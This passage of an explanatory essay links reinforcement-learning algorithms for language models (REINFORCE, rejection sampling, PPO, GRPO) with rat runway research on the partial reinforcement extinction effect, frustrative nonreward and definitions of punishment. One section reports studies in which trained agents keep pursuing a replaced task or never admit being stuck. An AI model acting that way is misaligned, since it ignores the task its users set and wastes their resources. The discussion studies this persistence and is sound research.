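# Advantage baselines and whether failed rollouts act as nonreward or punishment

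## The training methods, the animal experiments and the argument that links them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of large language models use it for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer program can check. The model writes an answer, the checker marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm alters the model to make right answers more likely. The name comes from the psychology of animal learning, where reinforcing a response means strengthening it by following it with food or some other reward. Experimenters have known since the middle of the twentieth century that an animal that got food for only some of its responses will often keep responding longer after the food stops than an animal that got food every time. Language models in training also succeed only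 some of the time, so training might make them unusually persistent too. That depends partly on whether a failed attempt leaves the behaviour unchanged or discourages it as a punishment would, and the common training algorithms differ on this point.

### The basic update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and builds a response by sampling one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the model's policy as π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or, for an agent that runs commands or browses the web, to its last action.

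In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward is often 1 if the answer agrees with the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this method as very similar to training on human preferences, except that the separate model that scores responses becomes optional. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate p, the probability that a rollout succeeds.

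The aim of training is to raise p. Since p is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward, the direction in which p rises fastest is the same sum with each probability replaced by its gradient (its direction of steepest increase). Nobody can list every response. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average, and sampling can estimate an average. The result is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Draw N rollouts y₁ to y_N and move the model's parameters in the direction

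(1/N) × [ r₁ ∇log π(y₁|x) + … + r_N ∇log π(y_N|x) ]

where r_i is the reward of rollout i and ∇log π(y_i|x) is the direction that makes that rollout more probable.

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts on an algebra problem and two are right. The two correct rollouts enter the sum with weight 1 and the six wrong ones with weight 0, so the content of the wrong rollouts doesn't affect the update. Thrampoulidis and colleagues criticize the estimator because it "entirely ignores wrong responses" and has high variance.

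A wrong answer can still become less likely under this rule, but only when the model draws a correct one. Suppose a model chooses among three one-token answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is correct. If it draws the first answer, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. If it draws the second, the step raises that answer's score (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) by 0.7 units and lowers the other two by 0.5 and 0.2. Because probabilities must add up to one, making the correct answer more likely makes the others less likely. If every reward were 0 from some point on, the policy would stop changing.

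All of this depends on scoring a failure as 0. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) score a wrong answer as −1, so even a REINFORCE step without a baseline makes the sampled answer less likely.

### Rejection sampling, PPO and GRPO

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples many rollouts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives the rule for a single prompt, which is to average the gradients of the correct answers and skip the step if there are none.

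Rejection sampling closely resembles REINFORCE, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, shows. If every token but the last gets a reward of zero, and the last gets 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, the REINFORCE sum reduces to a sum over the correct rollouts. As in rejection sampling, a failed rollout then adds no term of its own. The sum points in the same direction as the imitation step, provided the rollouts come from the current model rather than a stored older one. REINFORCE divides by the number of all rollouts and rejection sampling by the number of correct ones, so with two successes in eight the imitation step is four times as large.

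PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. It subtracts this prediction, the baseline, from the actual reward to get the advantage. A rollout that receives zero reward has a negative advantage if the critic predicted a positive reward. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a critic. It samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each rollout's reward and usually rescales the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If at least one rollout in the group succeeds, the failed rollouts have below-average rewards, and the update makes their tokens less likely.

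The contrast between the two families predates today's models. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) compared an imitation method with REINFORCE plus a learned baseline, in a system that answered questions and got feedback from a teacher. It gave as a major difference that the imitation method copies only correct behaviour, while REINFORCE also uses incorrect behaviour. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this use of incorrect responses as a gain in efficiency, since every generated response can then be used for training.

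### The runway experiment

The animal result comes from experiments with two phases. In the first, acquisition, animals learn that a response brings food. One group gets food after every response (continuous reinforcement), and the other after only some responses (partial reinforcement). In the second phase, extinction, the experimenter stops giving food to both groups and measures how long or how vigorously each keeps responding.

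The classic apparatus is a straight runway, and *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes a typical partial reward schedule for one. After three days of getting used to the alley, each rat made two runs a day for ten days, five or six minutes apart. The experimenter put the rat in a start box, waited ten seconds and raised the doors, and the rat ran to a goal box at the far end. The goal box held food on about half of the runs, in an irregular order. There was food on both runs on the first day, only on the first run on the second day, and on neither run on the third. On the runs without food, the rat simply found the goal box empty, with no shock or loud noise.

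In *Perseveration of the partial reinforcement effect in extinction with rats*, Calef, Choban and colleagues gave ten albino rats partial reinforcement in a straight alley and ten continuous reinforcement. All twenty then went through extinction, continuous reward, extinction, continuous reward and a final extinction. The partially rewarded rats were more persistent, and the difference remained after both stages in which every rat got food every time.

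This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect, or PREE. It looks odd because the animal that was rewarded more often gives up sooner. If each reward simply strengthened the response and each omission weakened it, that animal should persist longer. In a review of research on extinction, Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) still list the effect among the field's paradoxes. *Avian Emotions* calls it ubiquitous across many conditions and species, including birds.

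The effect is a little less general than that. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) report in *Affective–associative two-process theory* that it appears most consistently when different subjects get the different schedules. When the same subject gets both, one schedule per signal, some experiments find the effect and others find its opposite. Toads have also shown the opposite effect. In one runway study described in *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, the reward was a fixed time in a pool of water, and the toads that got it on every run were slower to stop running.

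In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained mice with signals that were followed by food either every time or only sometimes, but equalised the amount of food per second of signal. With the rate equalised, the schedule made no difference to how quickly responding declined in extinction, although they note that earlier work with a similar control had found the PREE. Unlike rats in a runway, the mice did not have to do anything to get the food, so the result bears less directly on the comparison with a model that must produce the right answer. The PREE is real and common, but it is a finding about particular procedures, so anyone who applies it to language models has to say which features of those procedures carry over.

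In the obvious mapping, a rollout corresponds to a run down the runway, a correct answer to the food, and a prompt with a pass rate of one half to a 50% reward schedule. One difference is that the experimenter decides which runs are rewarded, while in training the reward depends on what the model wrote, so the pass rate rises as the model improves.

### The argument against the comparison

The argument that baselines break the mapping is a reconstruction based on the update rules and the animal experiments. It has four premises.

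1. On the nonreward trials of a partial schedule, nothing pushes the response down.
2. Under PPO and GRPO, the update pushes a zero-reward rollout down.
3. What pushes a response down is punishment.
4. Persistence after partial reinforcement depends on nonreward not being punishment.

Therefore the comparison with partially reinforced animals fails for models trained with PPO or GRPO. It could hold only for models trained with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which discards failed rollouts, so they contribute no gradient of their own.

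The premises need different kinds of support. Whether PPO and GRPO make failed rollouts less likely is a matter of arithmetic. GRPO generally does, but when every rollout in a group earns zero, each reward equals the average and GRPO makes no change. Whether making a response less likely counts as punishment depends on the definition. Some definitions require only that a consequence make the response rarer, while others also require something aversive.

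The remaining two premises are claims about animals, and some learning rules in psychology fit the first exactly. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (Wechsler, Shearer and Erk, 2025) builds on one such rule, from Harley and from Roth and Erev. Each behaviour has a running total of the rewards it has earned, and its probability is its share of the grand total. Two behaviours with totals of 10 each are equally likely. If the first then earns 1, its probability rises to 11/21, or about 52%. If it earns 0, the probabilities don't change. A rat that learned this way would be no less likely to run after finding the goal box empty, and it would never slow down in extinction, when every run earns 0. Real rats do slow down, so the rule cannot fully explain how the animals in the runway behave, at least without some added forgetting or a rival behaviour that is rewarded.

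There is also experimental evidence against the idea that an unrewarded trial has no effect on the animal. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning* (2019) trained rats with two signals, a single stimulus and the same stimulus combined with a second one. One signal was partially reinforced and the other continuously. How far persistence spread from one signal to the other depended on which had been partially reinforced. The study concluded that the effect requires the rats to learn something about the unrewarded trials, and that the probability of reward per trial does not explain it alone. Rats could learn something from an unrewarded trial without the trial weakening their response, but the finding makes it less obvious that no weakening occurs. The premise that persistence requires nonreward to be free of punishment could also be tested. It would be false if animals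 became just as persistent when some trials brought a mild punishment.

### Why the answer matters

People use the animal comparison to predict whether a trained agent will keep trying when effort no longer works. If the comparison held, a model trained on tasks it passes half the time should persist longer at an impossible task than one trained on tasks it nearly always passes. A developer would want to know that before leaving an agent unsupervised with a large budget and a tool that might be broken. If the four-step argument is right, the PREE doesn't support this prediction for models trained with PPO or GRPO.

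Direct tests of persistence in trained models give mixed results. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in a few games never works and the player must use a hammer instead. If the key never works in 5% of games, the better choice is to try it again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After training with a form of GRPO, these probabilities were 10% and 77%, so the models had become more persistent after one failure and less persistent after two, moving toward the better choice in both cases.

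The results were different when the games the models first learned from rarely showed the switch. When the hammer was used in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, the models did not learn to use it in any of 90 training runs, and training reduced their small initial probability of using it by between a quarter and a half. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) also found more persistence after ordinary reinforcement learning. In all three of its test environments, agents became more likely to continue with actions from the old task after the experimenters had replaced it with a new one.

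All of this can be explained without the PREE. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives a simpler reason why agents might fail to stop. If a training environment contains no user to return to, an agent can never earn a reward by admitting it is stuck, so training can only reinforce sticking with the task. An agent from such an environment would look stubborn whatever its pass rate had been. The puzzle experiment does not separate the two explanations either, because the key jams one time in five in every normal game and no group has a key that always works. A test of the animal prediction would have to vary how often effort was rewarded during training, hold fixed which behaviours could earn a reward, and then stop the rewards.

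## Nonreward, the omission of an expected reward, and punishment

The first premise of the argument is that nothing weakens the response on the unrewarded trials of a partial schedule, when the rat runs to an empty goal box. Psychologists treat an empty box as a different event for a rat that found food there five minutes ago than for one that has never found food there, even though an empty box seems neutral.

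### Four outcomes of a response

A rat that explores an unfamiliar box and finds nothing experiences plain nonreward, because it had no reason to expect a reward. If the box held food on earlier visits, finding it empty is the omission of an expected reward. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) review a century of research in *Frustrative nonreward* and report that psychologists introduced the term "frustrative nonreward" to distinguish the two. They use the term only for the animal's reaction and call the procedure an "unexpected reward downshift". The experimenter can leave the reward out, shrink it, delay it or put it out of reach, provided the animal has learned to expect something better in that situation. In one of the earliest examples, from Edward Tolman's laboratory in 1928, monkeys that expected a banana but found lettuce rejected the lettuce, which they would normally eat, and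 behaved aggressively toward the experimenter.

Punishment can be positive or negative. Positive punishment adds something aversive after a response. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) lists a brief footshock, a puff of air and bitter quinine in a sweet drink as the usual choices with animals. Negative punishment takes away something pleasant. In a computer task described in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, people earned points with two responses. One of them also brought up an enemy spaceship 20% of the time, and its attack wiped out 20% of the player's points unless the player raised a shield. As a group, the players came to prefer the safe response.

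Omission and negative punishment are easy to confuse because the animal ends up without a reward in both. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues distinguish them by the effect of the response. In negative punishment, the response makes the animal lose a reward it would otherwise have had, whereas in extinction no reward comes whatever the animal does. By this test, an empty goal box is not negative punishment, because a rat that stayed in the start box would have gone without food too.

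### Two definitions of punishment

*B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment* (Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto, 2019) distinguishes two definitions of punishment used by behaviour analysts, procedural and functional. Skinner's 1953 definition is procedural. It covers presenting an aversive stimulus or withdrawing a rewarding one after a response, whether or not the response becomes rarer. In 1935 Skinner had treated punishment as the mirror image of reinforcement, but he began to doubt this in 1938. In his mature view, punishment does not directly weaken a response. Instead, the punished animal responds less because it has learned to do other things that prevent the aversive stimulus.

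Under the functional definition, which Azrin and Holz gave in 1966, a consequence is a punishment if it makes the response that produced it less probable. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces, hears a passer-by remark that this is inconsiderate, and does it less often afterwards. The remark was a punishment. Pain, fear and discomfort are not part of the definition, so a shock too weak to reduce lever pressing isn't a punisher, however unpleasant it may be.

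A definition that relies on aversive stimuli needs an independent way to identify them. The usual test is whether animals will learn a response that lets them escape the stimulus. Church (1963) complained that very few experimenters had run this test. Some had punished pigeons with shocks of under a tenth of a second, which probably end too soon for a pigeon ever to learn to escape them.

An unrewarded run doesn't automatically count as punishment under either definition. The procedural definition seems to exclude it, because the experimenter adds nothing aversive and takes away nothing the rat already had, unless the rat's own reaction to the missing food counts as the aversive event. Under the functional definition, the run is punishment only if the rat runs less readily after an empty goal box than it otherwise would, which has to be measured.

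Extinction also reduces responding, but it differs from punishment in what happens to the reward. Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, compare the two in rats that press a lever for alcohol or cocaine. In extinction, the drug no longer comes, and the rat learns that pressing leads to nothing. In punishment, the drug keeps coming, but some presses also bring a shock, so the rat learns a second consequence of the same response. Random shocks that did not depend on pressing did not change how much alcohol the rats took. After either procedure, the rats start pressing again when they return to the chamber where they first learned to do it.

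A shock can also reduce responding by providing information about reward. William Estes reported in 1944 that rats stopped responding sooner when shock was added to extinction, but responded more again once the shocks ended. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* recounts Azrin and Holz's suggestion that the shock had signaled that no food was available, which would explain at least part of the drop in responding.

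### What learning rules do with a zero

Psychologists' formal models differ on whether an unrewarded trial changes anything. Under the Roth–Erev rule, which only adds up past rewards, a reward of zero changes nothing. The rule has no term for expectation, so it treats plain nonreward the same as the omission of a reward that had come a hundred times before. Wechsler and colleagues report that Harley and the team of Roth and Erev each found that simulations with the rule often matched observations of animals and people.

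Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, who worked on probabilistic models of learning in the 1950s, left the effect of nonreward open. In their approach each kind of outcome has its own operator, a formula that turns the probability of a response before the trial into its probability afterwards:

new p = a × p + (1 − a) × λ

Here p is the probability of the response, not the pass rate of a language model. The outcome moves p toward λ, and a, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how slowly. For a reward, λ is normally 1. For nonreward, the modeller has to choose λ and a. If a is 1, nothing changes, as in the Roth–Erev rule. If λ is 0 and a is 0.8, one unrewarded trial lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4. A modeller could also set λ to 1, in which case unrewarded runs would strengthen running. The framework therefore can't settle the premise, but it shows that "no effect" is one assumption among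 several.

The model of Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, from 1972, builds expectation into the rule:

change in expectation = learning rate × (reward − expectation)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Rescorla and Wagner wrote the model for Pavlovian conditioning, where a signal precedes food whatever the animal does, and when several signals occur together, the expectation is their sum. Researchers have since used the same kind of update for the value of actions. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward worth 1, a single unrewarded trial has these effects:

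| Expectation before | Prediction error | Change | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is neutral, and it describes plain nonreward. A rat on a 50% schedule will spend most of its training near the middle row, where each empty goal box lowers its expectation by about 0.1 and each piece of food raises it by about 0.1, so the expectation stays around a half. If unrewarded runs had no effect in this model, the food would push the expectation toward 1, and the rat would eventually expect as much as one on a 100% schedule.

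However, the model does not explain the PREE. In extinction, five omissions in a row lower an expectation of 1.0 to 0.33 and an expectation of 0.5 to 0.16. If responding followed expectation, the continuously rewarded rat would respond more strongly throughout extinction, but in runways the partially rewarded rat usually persists longer. So even if an omission weakens the response, some other process must make partially rewarded animals persistent.

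An experiment with mice illustrates the difference between this kind of weakening and punishment. In *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, Nishio, Kondo and colleagues (2024) trained mice to pull a lever for water after one of two tones. At first, every pull brought water and none brought a puff of air, and the mice pulled on more than 90% of trials. In the next stage, five mice still got water on every pull, but 90% of pulls after tone A also brought a puff of air near the eye, against 10% after tone B. Seven other mice never got the air puff, but only 10% of their pulls after tone A brought water, against 90% after tone B. Both groups trained until they pulled on fewer than half of the tone A trials and more than half of the tone B trials.

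Nishio and colleagues fitted several learning models to each mouse's choices. Some models included a punishment term, which subtracted an extra amount from the value of pulling the lever after an air puff in one group of mice and after an omitted reward in the other. Depending on the measure of fit, models with this term fitted best for four or five of the five air-puff mice, while a model without it fitted best for five or six of the seven omission mice. That model instead gave the mouse a small hidden reward for not pulling, since not pulling saves effort.

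All the models they compared subtract the current value, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does, so an unrewarded pull lowers the value of pulling with or without the punishment term. Suppose the value is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. One omission lowers the value to 0.4 without the punishment term, and to 0.3 with a term of strength 0.5. Over many omissions the value falls toward zero in the first case and toward −0.5 in the second. The experiment suggests that omission removes the value of a response without making it negative. It can't show whether omission leaves the value untouched, because none of the candidate models allowed for that. Nishio and colleagues call the missing water negative punishment, but it doesn't meet the test that Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues use, because a mouse that left the lever alone got no water either.

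### Evidence that omission is aversive

A missing reward could lower an animal's expectation without bothering it, so an experiment showing that omission is aversive must find an effect beyond the lower value of the new reward. The oldest method is successive negative contrast, which compares animals whose reward has got worse with animals that have only ever had the worse reward. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* traces it to an experiment by Elliott in 1928. Rats that were switched from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less, then ran a maze more slowly than rats that had always been given seeds. Both groups were running for the same food, so its quality can't account for the difference. Crespi later found the same effect in a runway after reducing the amount of food.

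Much of the recent work uses sugar water. Green and colleagues describe a procedure in which rats get access to 32% sucrose for ten sessions, typically of five minutes each, and then only 4% in the eleventh. The rats drink far less of the weaker solution at first, but over the following sessions they recover to the level of rats that have always had 4%. In a related experiment, rats chose between a lever that had signalled 12 food pellets and one that had signalled 2, and they preferred the first. After the experimenters cut the first lever's reward to 2 pellets, the rats switched to the other lever, although both now signalled the same amount.

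Anti-anxiety drugs such as chlordiazepoxide reduce the drop in drinking, which is some evidence that the drop involves distress. But they work only once the rat has some experience of the weaker solution. With sessions of the usual length, they had no effect in the first session and a clear effect in the second. When experimenters extended the first session to 20 minutes, chlordiazepoxide began to work in the second five minutes. Green and colleagues explain the pattern as a conflict between hunger, which draws the rat to the sugar, and its memory of the disappointment, which keeps it away. Consistent with this, rats that are already full don't show the effect. Because the drugs don't work right away, the initial drop may have a less emotional cause. Rats also explore more after losing a reward, so they might be looking for the missing sugar. Some researchers still dispute that contrast effects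 reflect an aversive state.

In 1952, Amsel and Roussel used a double runway to test how omitting an expected reward affects what a rat does next. The rat runs down one alley to a goal box, then down a second alley to another. It runs faster in the second alley when the first goal box is unexpectedly empty than when it contains food. Amsel took this as a sign that frustration adds to the rat's motivation. But the difference could also arise because eating slows the rat down, with the empty box having no effect on its speed.

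Later experiments partly supported both explanations. When a signal for reward made the nonreward surprising, animals still sped up, even with the effects of reward and nonreward equated. Another experiment used a chamber version in which the first part of each trial was rewarded only sometimes and the second part always. With a gap of 2 seconds between the two parts, the animals responded faster after an omission than after a reward. As the gap grew to 20 seconds, the difference disappeared. Responding after an omission slowed down as the boost from frustration wore off, and responding after food sped up as the slowing effect of eating wore off.

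In the double runway, omitting an expected reward immediately makes the animal run harder, so the experiment is hard to use as evidence that omission weakens a response. Amsel's theory allows for this. *Avian Emotions* lists four effects of frustration that he described: invigoration, suppression, persistence and regression. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, argue that a little frustration raises motivation and a lot lowers it. If so, omission can strengthen or weaken a response, depending on how strong the frustration is and how long it lasts.

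The body's reaction to nonreward is more like its reaction to an unpleasant event. Green and colleagues report that unexpected loss of reward raises heart rate, blood pressure and the stress hormone corticosterone. The loss also combines with other stressors. Restraining rats before a reward reduction strengthened suppression, but restraint had no such effect on rats whose reward stayed the same. In another experiment, rats responded more vigorously at the start of extinction, but not if their adrenal glands had been removed, which drastically reduces circulating stress hormones. Animals also try to escape when a reward is omitted. This is probably the most relevant finding for the definition of punishment, since Church said experimenters had neglected to test for escape.

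However, omission differs from shock in more than strength. According to *Avian Emotions*, pigeons readily peck at another pigeon, or a stuffed one, during periods without reward, but they don't seem to attack a stuffed pigeon when they receive shocks. In the mouse experiment, a drug that silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, made mice pull more often after the tone that signalled air puffs but made no difference after the tone that signalled missing water. The samples were small, but the result fits the finding that omission and the air puff needed different models.

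Brain recordings show a signal that resembles the negative prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Many midbrain dopamine neurons become less active when an expected reward fails to arrive, and this dip supports learning from the omission. The lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain that suppresses these neurons, becomes more active at the same moment. In people, omitting an expected squirt of orange juice also activates the habenula. These signals are good evidence that the brain registers omission as worse than expected, but weaker evidence that omission hurts, since a system could track errors without distress.

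Human brain imaging has helped less here than it could have because, as Green and colleagues note, many studies treat nonreward as a neutral baseline and measure the response to reward against it. That comparison can't show whether omission has an effect of its own. Suppose activity in a region rises by 3 units after a reward and falls by 2 after an omission. The difference is 5, the same as if activity had risen by 5 after a reward and not changed after an omission.

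### Unrewarded trials on a partial schedule

Most of this evidence comes from animals that lost a reward they had been getting every time. A rat on a partial schedule has found the goal box empty before and only partly expects a reward, so each omission should surprise it less. The evidence may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary unrewarded trial.

Some experiments used partial schedules and also found a reaction. One was the chamber version of the double runway, where the first part of each trial was rewarded only some of the time and the animals could not predict when. In a double alley, rats were more aggressive toward another rat on unrewarded trials than on rewarded ones. Animals of several species become aggressive when switched from continuous to partial reinforcement. But aggression is not a dependable sign of frustration, since dominant male rats became less aggressive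 toward a familiar partner after water replaced their 32% sucrose.

The reaction also seems to fade. Rats usually respond more vigorously in their first session of extinction, but rats that had been on a partial schedule did not. Rats also often drink more alcohol after their sugar reward is reduced, and earlier partial reinforcement removes this effect too. Amsel explained the fading by counterconditioning, in which the animal learns to associate anticipated frustration with the food that sometimes follows. Whatever the mechanism, an empty goal box may bother the rat much less late in training than in the first few days.

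Omitting an expected reward can also encourage an animal to keep trying. In an experiment by Green and colleagues, rats repeated a sequence of actions for a reward that came only some of the time. When the reward failed to come, the usual dopamine neurons became less active, and slightly later another group became more active. When the researchers used light during the omissions to stimulate the fibres that carry dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, the rats kept pursuing the reward even after it had stopped altogether. If both groups of neurons contribute to learning, the same missing reward lowers the animal's expectation and helps to keep it trying.

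"Neutral nonreward" therefore accurately describes only a few trials on a partial schedule, namely the first ones, before the rat expects anything, and any later ones on which it can tell in advance that there will be no food. On the rest, the rat has some expectation of food, and the most natural reading of the evidence is that an empty goal box lowers it. The first premise is false if it means that these trials have no weakening effect. The experimenter still adds no shock or other penalty, and the rat usually keeps running. An expectation of 0.4 is still a good reason to run when the alternative is a start box that never contains food.

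## Why partially rewarded animals persist, and what nonreward contributes

Each unrewarded run lowers a rat's expectation of food, so something other than a high expectation must keep a partially rewarded rat running in extinction. The argument's fourth premise is that this other cause works only if nonreward isn't punishment. Psychologists disagree about why the PREE happens, and whether the premise holds depends on which explanation is right. In Amsel's theory, the unpleasantness of the empty goal box eventually makes the rat persistent. Other theories only require the rat to remember the empty box, and in some of them the unrewarded runs matter only because they make food less frequent.

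### Frustration as a reason to keep running

In Amsel's theory, the rat first learns to expect food, and from then on an empty goal box frustrates it. The alley comes to remind the rat of this frustration, so it begins to feel frustrated on its way to the goal. At first this anticipatory frustration makes the rat hesitate or turn back. But on a partial schedule the rat often runs on anyway and finds food, and after enough of these runs the anticipatory frustration prompts it to approach. A rat that gets food every time first becomes frustrated when extinction starts, and it has never learned to respond to frustration by running.

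Amsel borrowed the central step, counterconditioning, from Ivan Pavlov. Green and colleagues recount that Pavlov gave dogs a shock to the leg and then food. After several pairings, the dogs salivated at the shock instead of pulling the leg away, as they normally would have.

If Amsel is right, the fourth premise is nearly backwards. In his theory, the frustration caused by nonreward has to be aversive, or there would be nothing to countercondition. But it can't be so aversive that the rat stops running, because then the rat would never find the food that turns frustration into a signal to approach.

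The anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide abolished the PREE in a runway, and so did damage to the hippocampus. Unrewarded sessions also normally make rats react less when their sugar solution is later weakened, but rats given chlordiazepoxide before those sessions lost this protection. The drug may have made the sessions less frustrating, so that the rats had less frustration to get used to. However, chlordiazepoxide can also interfere with memory. Rats given it after their first session with a weaker solution took longer to adjust, apparently because they had not properly stored the memory of the new solution. A theory in which rats only have to remember nonreward could therefore also explain the drug results.

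Breeding experiments suggest the same thing as the drug experiments. Since the 1960s, breeders have selected one strain of rats for learning quickly to avoid an aversive event and another for learning slowly. The slow strain reacts more strongly when a reward gets worse and also shows a larger PREE, as one would expect if persistence develops from frustration. But the PREE is the difference in persistence between partially and continuously rewarded rats, so it could also be larger because the slow strain's continuously rewarded rats give up sooner.

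The best support for Amsel is that persistence transfers from one task to another. If rats learn how to respond to frustration, what they learn should apply wherever they are frustrated. Green and colleagues describe rats that had partial reinforcement, then continuous reinforcement in a different apparatus, with a different response and motivational state. In extinction on the second task, these rats persisted longer than rats without the earlier partial reinforcement. In another experiment, one group of rats had enough sessions with a weakened sugar solution to recover fully, while a second group had only one session. When both groups later ran down an alley for a reward that got worse, the first group did not show the usual drop in running. Training in avoiding an aversive event also affected how rats later reacted to weaker sugar, so the earlier experience need not involve a missing reward.

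Lowe and colleagues note that frustration theory does not account for a PREE within a single animal that gets both schedules, each with its own signal. If a rat has learned to run when frustrated, it should do so after either signal, and the partially reinforced signal should have no advantage.

Frustration also can't explain every case of the PREE. Sanderson and colleagues mention that mice trained with a signal for shock keep freezing longer in extinction if the shock followed the signal only some of the time. The unreinforced trials were the ones without a shock, which should have been a relief. So the PREE can occur even when nonreinforcement isn't aversive, although freezing in mice and running in rats may have different causes.

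### Remembering the unrewarded trials

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory explains this persistence without appealing to emotion. At the start of a run, the rat remembers how the last one ended. If the last run ended at an empty goal box and this one ends with food, the memory of the empty box becomes a cue for running. In extinction, every run follows an unrewarded one, so the partially rewarded rat keeps remembering an empty box, which it has learned to treat as a cue to run. For the continuously rewarded rat, that memory is new and has no connection with food.

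The order of the trials therefore matters as well as the percentage rewarded. Suppose one rat gets food on the first two runs of each session and an empty box on the last two, while another gets the empty boxes first. Both are on a 50% schedule, but only the second finds food after an empty box within a session. That rat should persist longer, particularly after two failures in a row, because it has learned to keep running after them. A learning rule that only tracks the average reward would treat the two rats alike.

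Under this theory, an unrewarded trial only has to be memorable. A mild shock, or even a flash of light, could have the same effect if the animal remembered it and then got food. *Avian Emotions* discusses an explanation of this kind for birds, in which they carry the memory of nonreward from one trial to the next. The theory requires a memory rather than a lingering sensation because, according to *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, rats show the PREE even when their trials are far enough apart to rule out such aftereffects.

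A simpler idea is that an animal stops responding when it notices that the food has stopped, which is harder to notice if food was already irregular. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* expresses this in terms of states, the situations that a learner treats as different. A learner that puts training and extinction into the same state won't behave differently when extinction begins. The paper cites a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which an artificial agent told states apart partly by how long ago it had last been rewarded, and the agent showed the PREE. The paper also predicts that if partially reinforced animals treat training and extinction as one situation, the response will be less likely to return after extinction, because the animals have no separate memory of training to go back to.

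Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed a version of this idea that depends on the rate of reward. Lowe and colleagues summarise it as a count of the expected rewards that fail to arrive. Suppose rats give up after missing ten expected rewards. A rat that used to find food on every run will give up after ten runs without food, while one that found food on half of its runs will take about twenty. The second rat looks twice as persistent, although both have missed the same number of expected rewards.

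Sanderson and colleagues equalised the rate of food across continuous and partial reinforcement and found no PREE in their mice, which gives this idea some support. For example, a 24-second signal that always ends in food delivers food at the same rate as a 12-second signal that ends in food half the time. Sanderson and colleagues doubt the earlier report of a PREE under a similar control, because the continuously reinforced mice in that study were responding more when extinction began. Those mice's responding had further to fall, and it never fell below that of the partially reinforced mice.

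In the experiment by Calef, Choban and colleagues, partially rewarded animals still persisted longer than animals that had always been rewarded, even after both groups had a period of continuous reward. If animals tracked only the recent rate of food, that period should have erased the difference, because the end of food would have been equally obvious to both groups. The effect also transfers to a new apparatus, which is hard to explain by the rate of food in the old one. Both results suggest that unrewarded trials have a lasting effect on the animals, whether through a tolerance for frustration or a memory of food following failure.

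### Explanations that need only the reward rate

In some theories, unrewarded trials only lower the animal's expectation or the rate of reward. One of these theories modifies the prediction-error model to fix its wrong implication that continuously rewarded animals should respond more strongly throughout extinction. *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* starts from the suggestion that surprising events cause arousal, which speeds up learning. The end of a reliable reward is more surprising than the end of an uncertain one, so the continuously rewarded animal learns faster that the reward has gone.

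This could produce the PREE. Suppose one rat starts with an expectation of 1 and another with an expectation of 0.5, and arousal sets their learning rates at 0.4 and 0.1. After one omission of food, the first rat's expectation is 0.6 and the second's is 0.45. After two omissions they are 0.36 and 0.41, and after five they are 0.08 and 0.30. This works only if the arousal outlasts the trial that caused it. If the learning rate depended only on the rat's current expectation, the first rat's expectation would fall to about 0.5 and then decline just as the second rat's did.

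John Nevin's behavioural momentum theory compares a response to a moving object. Frequent reward gives the response something like mass, which makes it harder to disrupt. This alone would predict the opposite of the PREE, but the end of frequent reward is also a bigger change in the animal's situation. The usual equation for extinction combines the two:

log₁₀(B_t / B₀) = −t × (c + d × r) / r^b

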